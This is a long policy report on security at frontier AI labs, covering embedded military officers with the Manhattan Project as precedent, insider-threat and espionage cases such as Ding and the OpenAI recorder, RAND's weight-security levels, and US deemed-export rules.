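The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the fullest American example of officers guarding scientific work from the inside. The Army put General Leslie Groves in charge in September 1942, and he gave most of the work to civilian organisations. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under contract. Army security officers worked on the sites alongside the contractors' staff and reported to Groves through a separate chain of command.

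Their work began with background checks. Applicants for sensitive jobs gave their fingerprints and filled in a questionnaire about their past and their associations. Investigators compared the answers with police and FBI files, and for people who would learn more about the project, they also questioned former employers and acquaintances. The work was too urgent to wait for these checks, so many scientists started before the Army had finished them, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Army counterintelligence officers distrusted him because of his Communist friends and relatives, and one recommended removing him from the project. In July 1943 Groves, the general responsible for building the bomb, ordered them to clear Oppenheimer anyway because he considered him essential. The officers could only investigate and advise, but they kept following Oppenheimer and opening his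 mail after Groves made the decision.

Groves's main protection was compartmentalisation. Most of the tens of thousands of workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. This kept secrets well but also hid dangers. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known example in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* (1975). The Army knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed and saw no danger at Oak Ridge, because the plant would never hold that much. But the officers there did not know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. The plant was storing uranium in ways that could have killed people. Feynman went there to explain. Oppenheimer had told him that, if the officers objected, he should say Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process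 worked. The officers agreed after a few minutes.

From late 1943, residents of Los Alamos handed in their letters unsealed, and censors sent back any that described the place, named colleagues or hinted at the work. Everybody shared one address, a post office box in Santa Fe. The Army also monitored long-distance calls and restricted travel. Feynman and his wife teased the censors with codes and letters cut into jigsaw pieces, until the censors made rules against both.

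The scientists resisted the Army more strongly over who would run the laboratory. Groves originally meant to commission them as officers, and Oppenheimer was willing. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher argued that scientists under military command would not be free to say that a superior was wrong. When Bacher accepted a post at Los Alamos, he wrote that his acceptance letter would become his resignation the day the laboratory became military. Groves gave way in February 1943. Oppenheimer would direct the science and be responsible for secrecy among the civilians, while an Army commander would run the site, its housing and its guards. The scientists were to join the Army later, when the dangerous work began, but they never did.

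Oppenheimer also won an exception to compartmentalisation for a weekly colloquium, where Los Alamos scientists discussed the whole problem across divisions. Groves disliked it but let it continue, since people who understood the aim could solve problems outside their own assignments. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, thought the concessions were too few. He resigned after about six weeks, partly because Groves had reprimanded Oppenheimer for discussing plutonium with the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, and he wrote that the security policy made the job far harder. Despite the security measures, Soviet spies were at work in Los Alamos from 1944.

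The Manhattan Project is an imperfect precedent for placing military officers in a private AI lab. The government paid for the project and owned the plants and the uranium, and the scientists knew that they had joined a wartime weapons programme. The Army could also keep the project's existence secret. An officer at a frontier lab would be guarding the property of a private company that sells its product to the public, among staff who never agreed to have anyone open their letters. The division of authority at Los Alamos does carry over to an AI lab. The commander there controlled site security and the director controlled the research, though Groves never observed this division perfectly, because a rule about who may talk to whom is also a decision about how people do research.

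### Whether officers oversee any frontier lab today

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any serving officer is stationed in an American frontier lab to oversee it. The Pentagon does send selected serving officers to work at private companies for up to a year under long-standing fellowship and training schemes, and Google has been among the hosts. These officers are there to learn how the company works and have no authority over it.

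The public record of 2026 points to methods other than placing officers inside the labs. Emil Michael's reporting system for the labs, which Stan describes as a source of early warnings, would be less necessary if officers were already inside them. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor may see as much as an embedded officer would, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the military cannot order the auditor to examine something else.

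Under the contracts that Biddle obtained, the Pentagon briefs all four companies on threats, and they brief the Pentagon in return. Under the OpenAI amendment, the company sends its own staff to the Pentagon.

This evidence has gaps. The Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI amendment before releasing it. The section's place in a contract for classified use suggests that it concerns the deployed system, not the company's offices, but nobody outside can confirm that. The August framework is also secret. Some NSA staff are military personnel, so the agency's joint work with the labs may well bring officers into their buildings for meetings or tests, though that is different from being stationed there. Employees of these companies often talk to reporters, so an officer who questioned staff or controlled access every day would be hard to hide, but a liaison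 officer who visited discreetly would be much easier to miss.

### Two forecasts that put the government inside the lab

Much of the public idea of soldiers in AI labs comes from two forecasts. In one of them, the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI might match human researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own development, and that no private company could protect such a technology from a determined foreign state. He therefore expected the American government to start some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers, a few hundred people, moving to a secure facility. The labs would not have to become state property. Aschenbrenner compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but with the government making the important decisions.

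*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, Chinese spies steal the weights of its best model in February 2027. The White House then tightens its control and adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. Later the government requires security clearances for work on the models. Some foreign employees lose their positions. So do some people who worry about AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. By autumn, a joint committee of officials and company leaders supervises the project.

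Neither *AI 2027* nor Aschenbrenner's forecast reports an existing arrangement. *AI 2027* comes closest to describing embedded officers, but they arrive only after a fictional theft, so the scenario gives readers who doubt the theft no reason to expect the officers. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends both on the speed of progress and on officials deciding that contracts and voluntary security are inadequate. He was right that Washington would become much more involved in the labs. So far it has done so through pre-release tests, export controls and voluntary partnerships, but it has not put researchers in a secure facility or officers on company security teams.

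Both works are more useful as arguments about incentives. A president who believed that a stolen model could decide a war would find it hard to leave protecting the model to a private security department, and would probably want people on site who obey orders.

### What an officer on site would add

Speed is the simplest reason for stationing officers in labs. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that "days matter" in a crisis, but that even the government's faster ways of hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months. A top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. If somebody were copying a model's weights out of a data centre, an officer who already had a clearance, a badge and the trust of the security team could act within minutes.

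Such an officer would be hard to find. The institute found that most people with the necessary skills work outside the government, many of them at the labs themselves, and that agencies' own teams are small and overextended. An officer who cannot tell an attack from an unusual training run will call an engineer, as the company would have done anyway. The institute prefers a reserve corps of experts from many organisations, whom the government would vet in advance, train together and call up in an emergency. The corps would be more skilled than a resident officer but slower to arrive. For most emergencies, named contacts on both sides and a secure line between them would save nearly as much time as an officer on site.

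Threat intelligence is a better reason for placing military officers inside AI labs. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service has recruited "someone on the inference team" at an American lab. The NSA may be unable to give the lab details without exposing how it intercepted the message. The lab has access logs that could identify the person, but doesn't know what to look for. An officer who could read both the secret report and the logs could compare them without giving the report to the lab or the logs to the NSA.

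A few company employees with clearances could do the same job as a military officer, and labs that do classified work already have such people. They would be loyal to the company and know its systems better. However, the agency that owns a secret decides who may see it, and it might show a serving officer more than it would show a company employee. So an officer would help most with the most sensitive intelligence and add little to the routine warnings that agencies already send.

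Advocates could also argue that an officer in the security team would give the government early warning of thefts from the lab. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to investigate quietly before telling anyone, since the news may frighten customers and bring lawsuits. The officer would hear of it on the first day. But managers who dislike his presence can hold difficult meetings without him, and no single person could follow the thousands of messages a lab produces every hour. A legal duty to report thefts within a fixed time, with penalties, would cover every lab and would not depend on an officer noticing. The two could work together, since an officer on site would make it riskier for a company to break the reporting law.

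### Objections to embedding

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows why divided loyalty is a serious problem. Rosen recounts that Anthropic refused contract language that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A military officer working in Anthropic's security team at the time would have reported to the institution that was punishing the company. He might have overheard which terms Anthropic was ready to concede, and its managers could not have been sure that he kept them to himself, even if he did.

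One remedy is to let the officer report only on theft, sabotage and espionage. The restriction would have to bind the officer's superiors as well, because an officer cannot refuse a lawful order to tell them more. A promise in the lab's contract with the Pentagon would be weak protection if the two were in dispute. It would also help to assign the monitoring to someone outside the department that negotiates the lab's contracts. An FBI agent could pass on threat intelligence, but the lab would then no longer have a military officer on site, and the FBI raises other worries because it can arrest people.

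Commercial conflicts arise because the Pentagon buys from several competing labs. An officer who spends two years at one lab and is then posted to another will remember the first lab's methods, and some valuable methods can be explained in a few sentences. He may also hope to work for a lab one day, which would give him a reason to overlook its failings. Gonzalez, writing for Brown University's Watson Institute in April 2024, argued more generally that growing defence contracts with technology companies could create conflicts of interest and make the Pentagon dependent on the companies' experts. Driscoll's move to OpenAI raises a similar concern, as the information-systems scholar Gwanhoo Lee suggested to Rogelberg.

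The government has dealt with these problems at arms factories for decades. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authority, and other rules limit what officials may own and which jobs they may take afterwards. A ban on officers moving between rival labs would also help. Such rules are good at stopping an officer from handing over a document, but they do much less to stop a hint in conversation that an approach is worth trying, which may be all a competent rival needs.

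Another worry is that military influence would spread from security to research. Groves's officers had no authority over physics, yet they set the rules on which physicists could talk to one another. An officer at an AI lab who can declare a project too sensitive for most of the staff can slow it down or change who leads it. The military's wishes as a customer could then also influence research. Two documents that Biddle obtained indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to reduce how often its model refused military requests, although both parties said that these were drafts and that the final contract contained no such provision.

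The reply is that money already gives the military more influence than one officer could. Each of the 2025 contracts was worth up to $200 million, and a company that wants the next one will consider the military's needs without an officer on site. That is true of product decisions but less convincing for basic research, which a contract for a finished model barely touches and a security officer would affect every day. If the government does send officers, the plant representatives' limits would be the safest starting point, with no power to direct research and a right of appeal against decisions to restrict access.

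The Manhattan Project is also the main evidence that military security can chill dissent. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing the terms of surrender and giving Japan a chance to accept them. They sent it through official channels, as the secrecy rules required. It passed through Groves's hands and reached the War Department too late, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The signatories had no lawful way to make their case in public. AI researchers often criticise their employers openly, resign in protest or speak to outside experts. Some would hesitate to do so if an officer in the building could label a subject sensitive.

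Supporters of embedding can answer that companies already silence employees through confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal, and that an officer might give employees a new way to report that their managers are hiding a danger. They can also point to the colloquium at Los Alamos, where staff argued freely, though that freedom depended on their keeping silent outside the laboratory. Many worries about AI also concern what the government may do with it, which makes a military officer a poor person to confide in. Researchers on temporary visas would probably be the most hesitant to speak, because they may fear that offending the officer could cost them their right to stay in the country as well as their jobs.

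## Insider threat: spying and theft from within AI companies

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to a company's technology will steal, leak or sabotage it. Insiders can include employees, contractors who maintain the servers, and customers who test a model before its release. The US government's definition also covers people who do harm unwittingly, such as an engineer who tells a new friend too much about his work.

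### Who counts as an insider

A recruited agent keeps his job while working for a foreign government, usually for money or out of loyalty. He wants to stay because years of access are worth more to a foreign intelligence service than a single theft of documents. Silicon Valley's clearest proven case comes from Twitter rather than an AI lab. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up private data about the Saudi government's critics and received a luxury watch and about $300,000. Prosecutors also accused a Saudi colleague, who had left the country before the FBI could arrest him.

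A foreign service can coerce an employee who has no wish to spy by threatening his relatives at home or threatening to expose something he has hidden. A background check at hiring may find nothing, because the pressure can begin years later. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors in the filing it made before selling shares to the public in November 2026 that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. No known prosecution at a frontier lab has involved such coercion, but its victims have good reason to keep quiet.

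Other employees take secrets to a rival or a start-up, often just before they resign. Anthony Levandowski copied 9.7 gigabytes of confidential files before leaving Google's self-driving car division in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him the following January. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging similar conduct involving consumer hardware. Fox Business' *Apple accuses OpenAI of telling recruits to bring Apple prototypes to interviews* describes the claims, which Apple has yet to prove. Neither dispute involves a foreign government.

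A leaker gives material to journalists, outside researchers or the public. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French lab Mistral posted the weights of an older Mistral model online. Mistral's chief executive called the culprit over-enthusiastic. A leaker can also be a whistleblower, but the two are different. American law protects people who report a suspected crime by disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but this protection does not cover posting weights on a forum.

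Sabotage is the least publicly documented insider threat. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model and later sued him for damages.

Hackers differ from all these people because they start with no authorised access and have to break in. Some outsiders instead try to get hired. Anthropic's filing describes the company as a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anyone who succeeds is an insider from his first day.

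Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires only a customer account. In his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith separates hacking, insiders and distillation because they call for different defences. He recommends countering distillation with identity checks on customers, limits on how fast they can query a model, and detection of coordinated accounts.

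### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From 2022 he copied confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers, including the design of its chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He took no model weights. To avoid notice, he pasted the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Feith puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported that Ding was secretly working with two companies based in China at the same time. He had founded one of them.

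Google missed most of this for more than a year. In December 2023 it noticed a later upload, but Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Google did not search his past network activity until a few weeks later, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It then found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China to make it look as if he was at work.

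Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets. They later added economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The evidence included his application to a talent programme sponsored by the city of Shanghai, in which he offered to help China reach international standards in computing power. His lawyers argued that Google had hardly protected the documents, since thousands of employees could open them. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the legislative news service Legis1. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

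The verdict establishes that Ding stole for his own business and also meant to benefit the Chinese state. The word "espionage" can mislead, because prosecutors did not have to show that an intelligence service had recruited him, and most of his conduct was typical of a dishonest founder.

### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li, an engineer who worked on xAI's Grok chatbot, accepted a job at OpenAI in the summer of 2025. According to the complaint xAI filed that August, he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account and resigned a few days later. xAI says it discovered the copying in a review of its security logs after he left, and that at a meeting his lawyer attended, he admitted taking files.

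In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order is meant to prevent harm until the court can hear the evidence, and is not a ruling on whether anyone stole anything. xAI also sued OpenAI. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because it did not describe misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a revised one.

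xAI's lawsuit against Li is civil, so the company can win damages or an injunction but cannot send him to prison. The alleged beneficiary was OpenAI, another American lab. Such a loss would matter much less to the government than theft by a foreign state, but it could be just as serious for xAI, because OpenAI has the computers and engineers to use a stolen method at once.

### The recorder at OpenAI

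On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper, and they worked out that it had been there for about two days. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had been an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

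OpenAI reported him to the FBI and dismissed him. Agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on parental leave with a one-way ticket. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight after the arrest.

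Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. He faces one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial begins on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they told the court that "additional serious charges" could follow. Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reported in late November that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. He was released on a $1 million bond. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to take him back into custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

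The alleged messages could be part of an innocent discussion with a royal about a job in the man's home country, or of an effort to recruit him as a spy, since job offers are a common recruitment method. Prosecutors don't have to establish which it was to prove the single charge, so even a conviction might leave the question open. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but that statement doesn't cover conversations, which a recorder would capture.

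### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models but is not a frontier lab itself. In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had developed a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. US intelligence agencies had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. Trump announced an FBI investigation on 8 November, and Jensen Huang resigned four days later, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that he had by then admitted to a romantic affair, and that US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, had recruited Alice Huang.

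These allegations against her remain unproven. China called them "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*). Megaspeed said that she had left more than a year earlier (Viviani (2026), *Megaspeed*). Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security, though its inquiry was still under way. The intelligence came from surveillance that outsiders cannot examine, and nobody has publicly identified a stolen document.

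If the suspicion is right, she was an outsider cultivating an insider, and an executive can become a source this way without knowing it. Limits on file access do little to protect a company in such a case, because its chief executive can open nearly all the files and the security staff work for him. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, thinks companies should teach executives to recognise manipulation and give colleagues a way to step in when the boss will not listen. He said that by the time someone raises the alarm, the executive may be too attached to accept the warning.

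### How far a handful of cases can be trusted

These cases show that one engineer can remove a great deal of valuable material and that even Google can take more than a year to notice, but they don't show how often this happens. A company that catches a thief may prefer to fire him quietly, and prosecutors may drop a case that would force an intelligence agency to explain in court what it knew. Careless people are also easier to catch. Ding pitched his company to a room full of investors, and whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI left it where staff could find it. An agent who only remembered what he heard in meetings he was allowed to attend would leave no such evidence.

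The nationalities of known suspects are an even worse guide, because investigators choose where to look. Suppose two groups of a thousand engineers each contain four thieves. If investigators watch the first group closely and catch two of its thieves, but catch only one in the second, the first group will look twice as dangerous even though both pose the same risk.

There is some reason to think that prosecutors charge Asian defendants on weaker evidence than others. The legal scholar Andrew Kim studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015 and found that about a fifth of the Asian defendants were never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. Charging on weaker evidence could explain this difference, but so could cases against Asian defendants being harder to prove. The study does not cover today's AI labs.

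The disagreement came up at a House China committee hearing in June 2026, where some witnesses spoke of decades of technology theft and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told Congress that past tensions with China had led to Asian Americans being "treated as suspects in their own country", in testimony quoted by Legis1. His examples included the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. These few cases cannot settle the separate question of whether nationality predicts spying at all.

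### What former officials told Congress

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing as part of its review of American intelligence 25 years after the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026), the hearing was meant to find out whether the intelligence agencies are equipped for the threats of the next 25 years. The witnesses quoted in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), all former officials, wanted the agencies to spend more on protecting AI companies.

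Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies" as well as at government secrets. H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, thought that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the agencies moved people to counterterrorism after 2001, leaving fewer to track China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies. Seth Jones, formerly of US Special Operations Command, said that many states are poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying.

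This was informed opinion, given more than two months before the arrest at OpenAI. The witnesses could explain why a spy would want to be inside a lab, but that doesn't show how many spies are there. Defense One pointed out that the White House has told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum computing research from foreign spies, but has set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

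The committee returned to the subject at a later hearing, where its chairman, Rick Crawford, accused China and Russia of "cultivating insiders" in the United States (House Intelligence Committee). At the same hearing, Feith proposed a lasting security agreement between the government and the labs. The government would give much the same help as under NSPM-11, and the labs would meet serious standards for monitoring and for privileged access, the extra permissions that let a few employees reach the most sensitive systems. When discussing insiders, Feith listed access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, but not nationality, as things for security teams to examine.

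### How the labs have responded

AI companies have hired people who used to catch spies for the government. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Ma takes these figures from Revelio Labs workforce data compiled by Reuters. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

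The numbers count new hires rather than total team size, and part of the increase reflects the companies' own growth. The autumn's scandals do not fully explain the increase either, since Anthropic's hiring had already risen the year before. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that there are not enough experienced people to meet the demand. The labs recruit some of their staff from the agencies that are supposed to help them.

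The usual standard for technical protection comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weight security, which set out five levels, each defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. The first level should stop amateurs, and the second professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third should stop criminal gangs and insiders, the fourth the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and the fifth those states' highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth level without government help. It advised labs to limit copies of the weights and access to them, and to make people who work with the weights use narrow, monitored interfaces. Google DeepMind now uses RAND's levels in its safety framework to state how well it should protect a model with given abilities.

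RAND designed its security levels to protect weights, so a lab could follow all of that advice and still lose its secrets to a recorder in a meeting room. Ding's 2,000 pages contained no weights either. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access after the arrest at OpenAI. The rules already kept Alfozan out of the meetings, so the weak point was apparently access to the room when nobody was using it.

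Some labs have therefore divided their buildings as well as their networks. Constantin writes, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces" and has separate meeting rooms for visitors and staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

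## The deemed export rule: sharing technology with a foreign colleague

Under the deemed export rule in American law, a company may need an export licence to show controlled technology to a foreign person, even if nothing leaves the building. The rule limits what employees may see according to their citizenship, whether or not anyone suspects them of theft.

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, administers the rule as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Chipmakers, aerospace firms and research universities have worked under it for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Under the rule, a company may employ anyone with permission to work in the United States, but it may need a licence before sharing certain things with them. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, argue that there is "no more effective way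 of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

### When showing counts as exporting

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines an export to include "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States (BIS, *Part 734*, 2026).

"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The drawings for a machine are technology, and so is an engineer's explanation of how to build it, but the machine itself is not. The deemed export rule also covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that the computer runs. A company can therefore let a foreign colleague run a finished program even if she would need a licence to read its source code. This exclusion applies even though an engineer can sometimes work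 back from object code to source code, a process that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as difficult and inefficient.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or learns it in a spoken or written exchange. Ten minutes at a whiteboard can be enough, but BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Potential access is not a release either. An engineer whose badge would open the right door has received nothing until he goes in and reads the material, and someone who can reach a properly encrypted file has received nothing if he has no key. Giving him the password, knowing that he will then read the file, needs the same permission as giving him the contents.

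The recipient must also be a foreign person, so green card holders and refugees are exempt. Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes that people often use "foreign national" to mean "foreign person", and BIS does so in its older answers.

The release then counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain counts as British, even while working in California, as long as he keeps that residency. If a person's status is uncertain, the company can ask BIS, which looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

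Finally, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to that country. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, and the licence requirements differ by destination. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and companies can usually share it without a licence.

Sharing even unlisted technology with some recipients requires a licence. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk. Its older answers describe an Indian researcher on sabbatical from a listed organisation. Because he still works for it, telling him something counts as telling his employer, and the American host needs a licence for any technology subject to the EAR. If he had left the organisation for good, the host would need one only for technology that requires a licence for India. A lab that invites a visiting scholar therefore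 needs to check whether a listed organisation still employs him, as well as his citizenship.

The rule also applies abroad. A lab that sends source code to its London office is making an ordinary export to Britain. Showing the code there to an Indian colleague without British residency is a "deemed reexport" to India, although BIS exempts some regular employees of foreign offices.

### Published work and research meant for publication

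The EAR generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, such as material in books, at open conferences or on public websites. There are narrow exceptions, including some encryption software and computer files for making guns. A researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor, as long as the material will become public if the journal accepts it.

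A second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It protects most university science, but it depends on the intention to publish. Once a company decides to keep a result secret, BIS treats the result as subject to the EAR. A frontier lab that published its training methods in 2019 but now keeps new ones secret has therefore brought the new methods under the regulations. Even then, sharing a method normally requires a licence only if the method is also on the control list.

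### The stricter rule for arms

The State Department runs a separate system for weapons and military equipment, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR covers "technical data", roughly the information needed to design, make or use an item on the US Munitions List. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, releasing such data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person is or has ever been a citizen, or is a permanent resident.

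A French citizen who gave up Chinese citizenship twenty years ago is French under the EAR but both French and Chinese under the ITAR. The difference matters because the State Department has a policy of denial for China, meaning it normally refuses a licence. The ITAR also generally require a licence for all foreign countries, including close allies, with limited exemptions.

### Four colleagues at one lab

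Suppose a lab in San Francisco holds unpublished source code that needs a licence for export to China, India or Russia, but not to France. No licence exception applies. Four engineers ask to read it. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the material were technical data for a weapon instead.

| Engineer | Under the EAR, an export to | Licence to read the code? | If it were ITAR technical data |
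|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | Yes | Licence needed, normally refused |
| US citizen born in China | No export | No | No licence needed |
| Indian citizen with a green card | No export | No | No licence needed |
| French citizen who has kept an earlier Russian citizenship | France | No | Licence needed, normally refused |

The Chinese citizen is a foreign person with no other citizenship, so the lab must apply for a licence before she reads the code. BIS exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security found no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

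Her colleague who was born in China is now an American citizen, and export law treats him like an engineer born in Ohio. The Indian engineer's green card has the same effect. Both must still obey the ordinary export rules, so either would need a licence to email the code to a friend in Shanghai or take it on a laptop to Bangalore.

Suppose a lab wants to share code that needs an export licence for Russia but not for France with an engineer who was a Russian citizen before she became a French one. She is a foreign person, but the lab needs no licence because the Export Administration Regulations go by her latest citizenship. If she had been born French and acquired Russian citizenship later, the lab would need a licence for Russia. If the code fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) instead, the order would make no difference. Sharing it would be an export to both countries,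 and the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Russia.

The four answers are very weak evidence of which engineer is likely to pass on the code. Under the EAR, a person's latest legal status determines when the government should examine them, and it does so only when there is a licence application. This differs from excluding people by nationality, since the Chinese engineer may well get her licence. For weapons data, however, the policy of denial comes close to exclusion.

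### Model weights and the control that BIS withdrew

The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone direct access to model weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the architecture together are the whole working model. It reaches this conclusion even though weights are a little like object code, in that a computer uses them and no person can read them. BIS also classed weights as technology the one time it put them on the control list.

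In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created an entry called 4E091 for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS used the amount of computing as a proxy for ability. Exporting such weights to any country would require a licence, and BIS would presume against granting one except for exports to the United States' 18 closest partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. BIS argued that a thief needs to succeed only once, because he can then copy the weights anywhere.

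The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal them. The threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. The rule put no new limits on customers who used a model through an app or a programming interface, where the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The most important exception to the licence requirement for lab staff covered deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the partner countries. Under this rule, a Chinese citizen working for OpenAI in San Francisco could have handled its weights without a licence, but would have needed one to handle such weights in the same city for a company with headquarters and a parent in China. BIS was mainly trying to control where copies of the weights were stored, and it accepted that American labs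 would go on employing foreigners.

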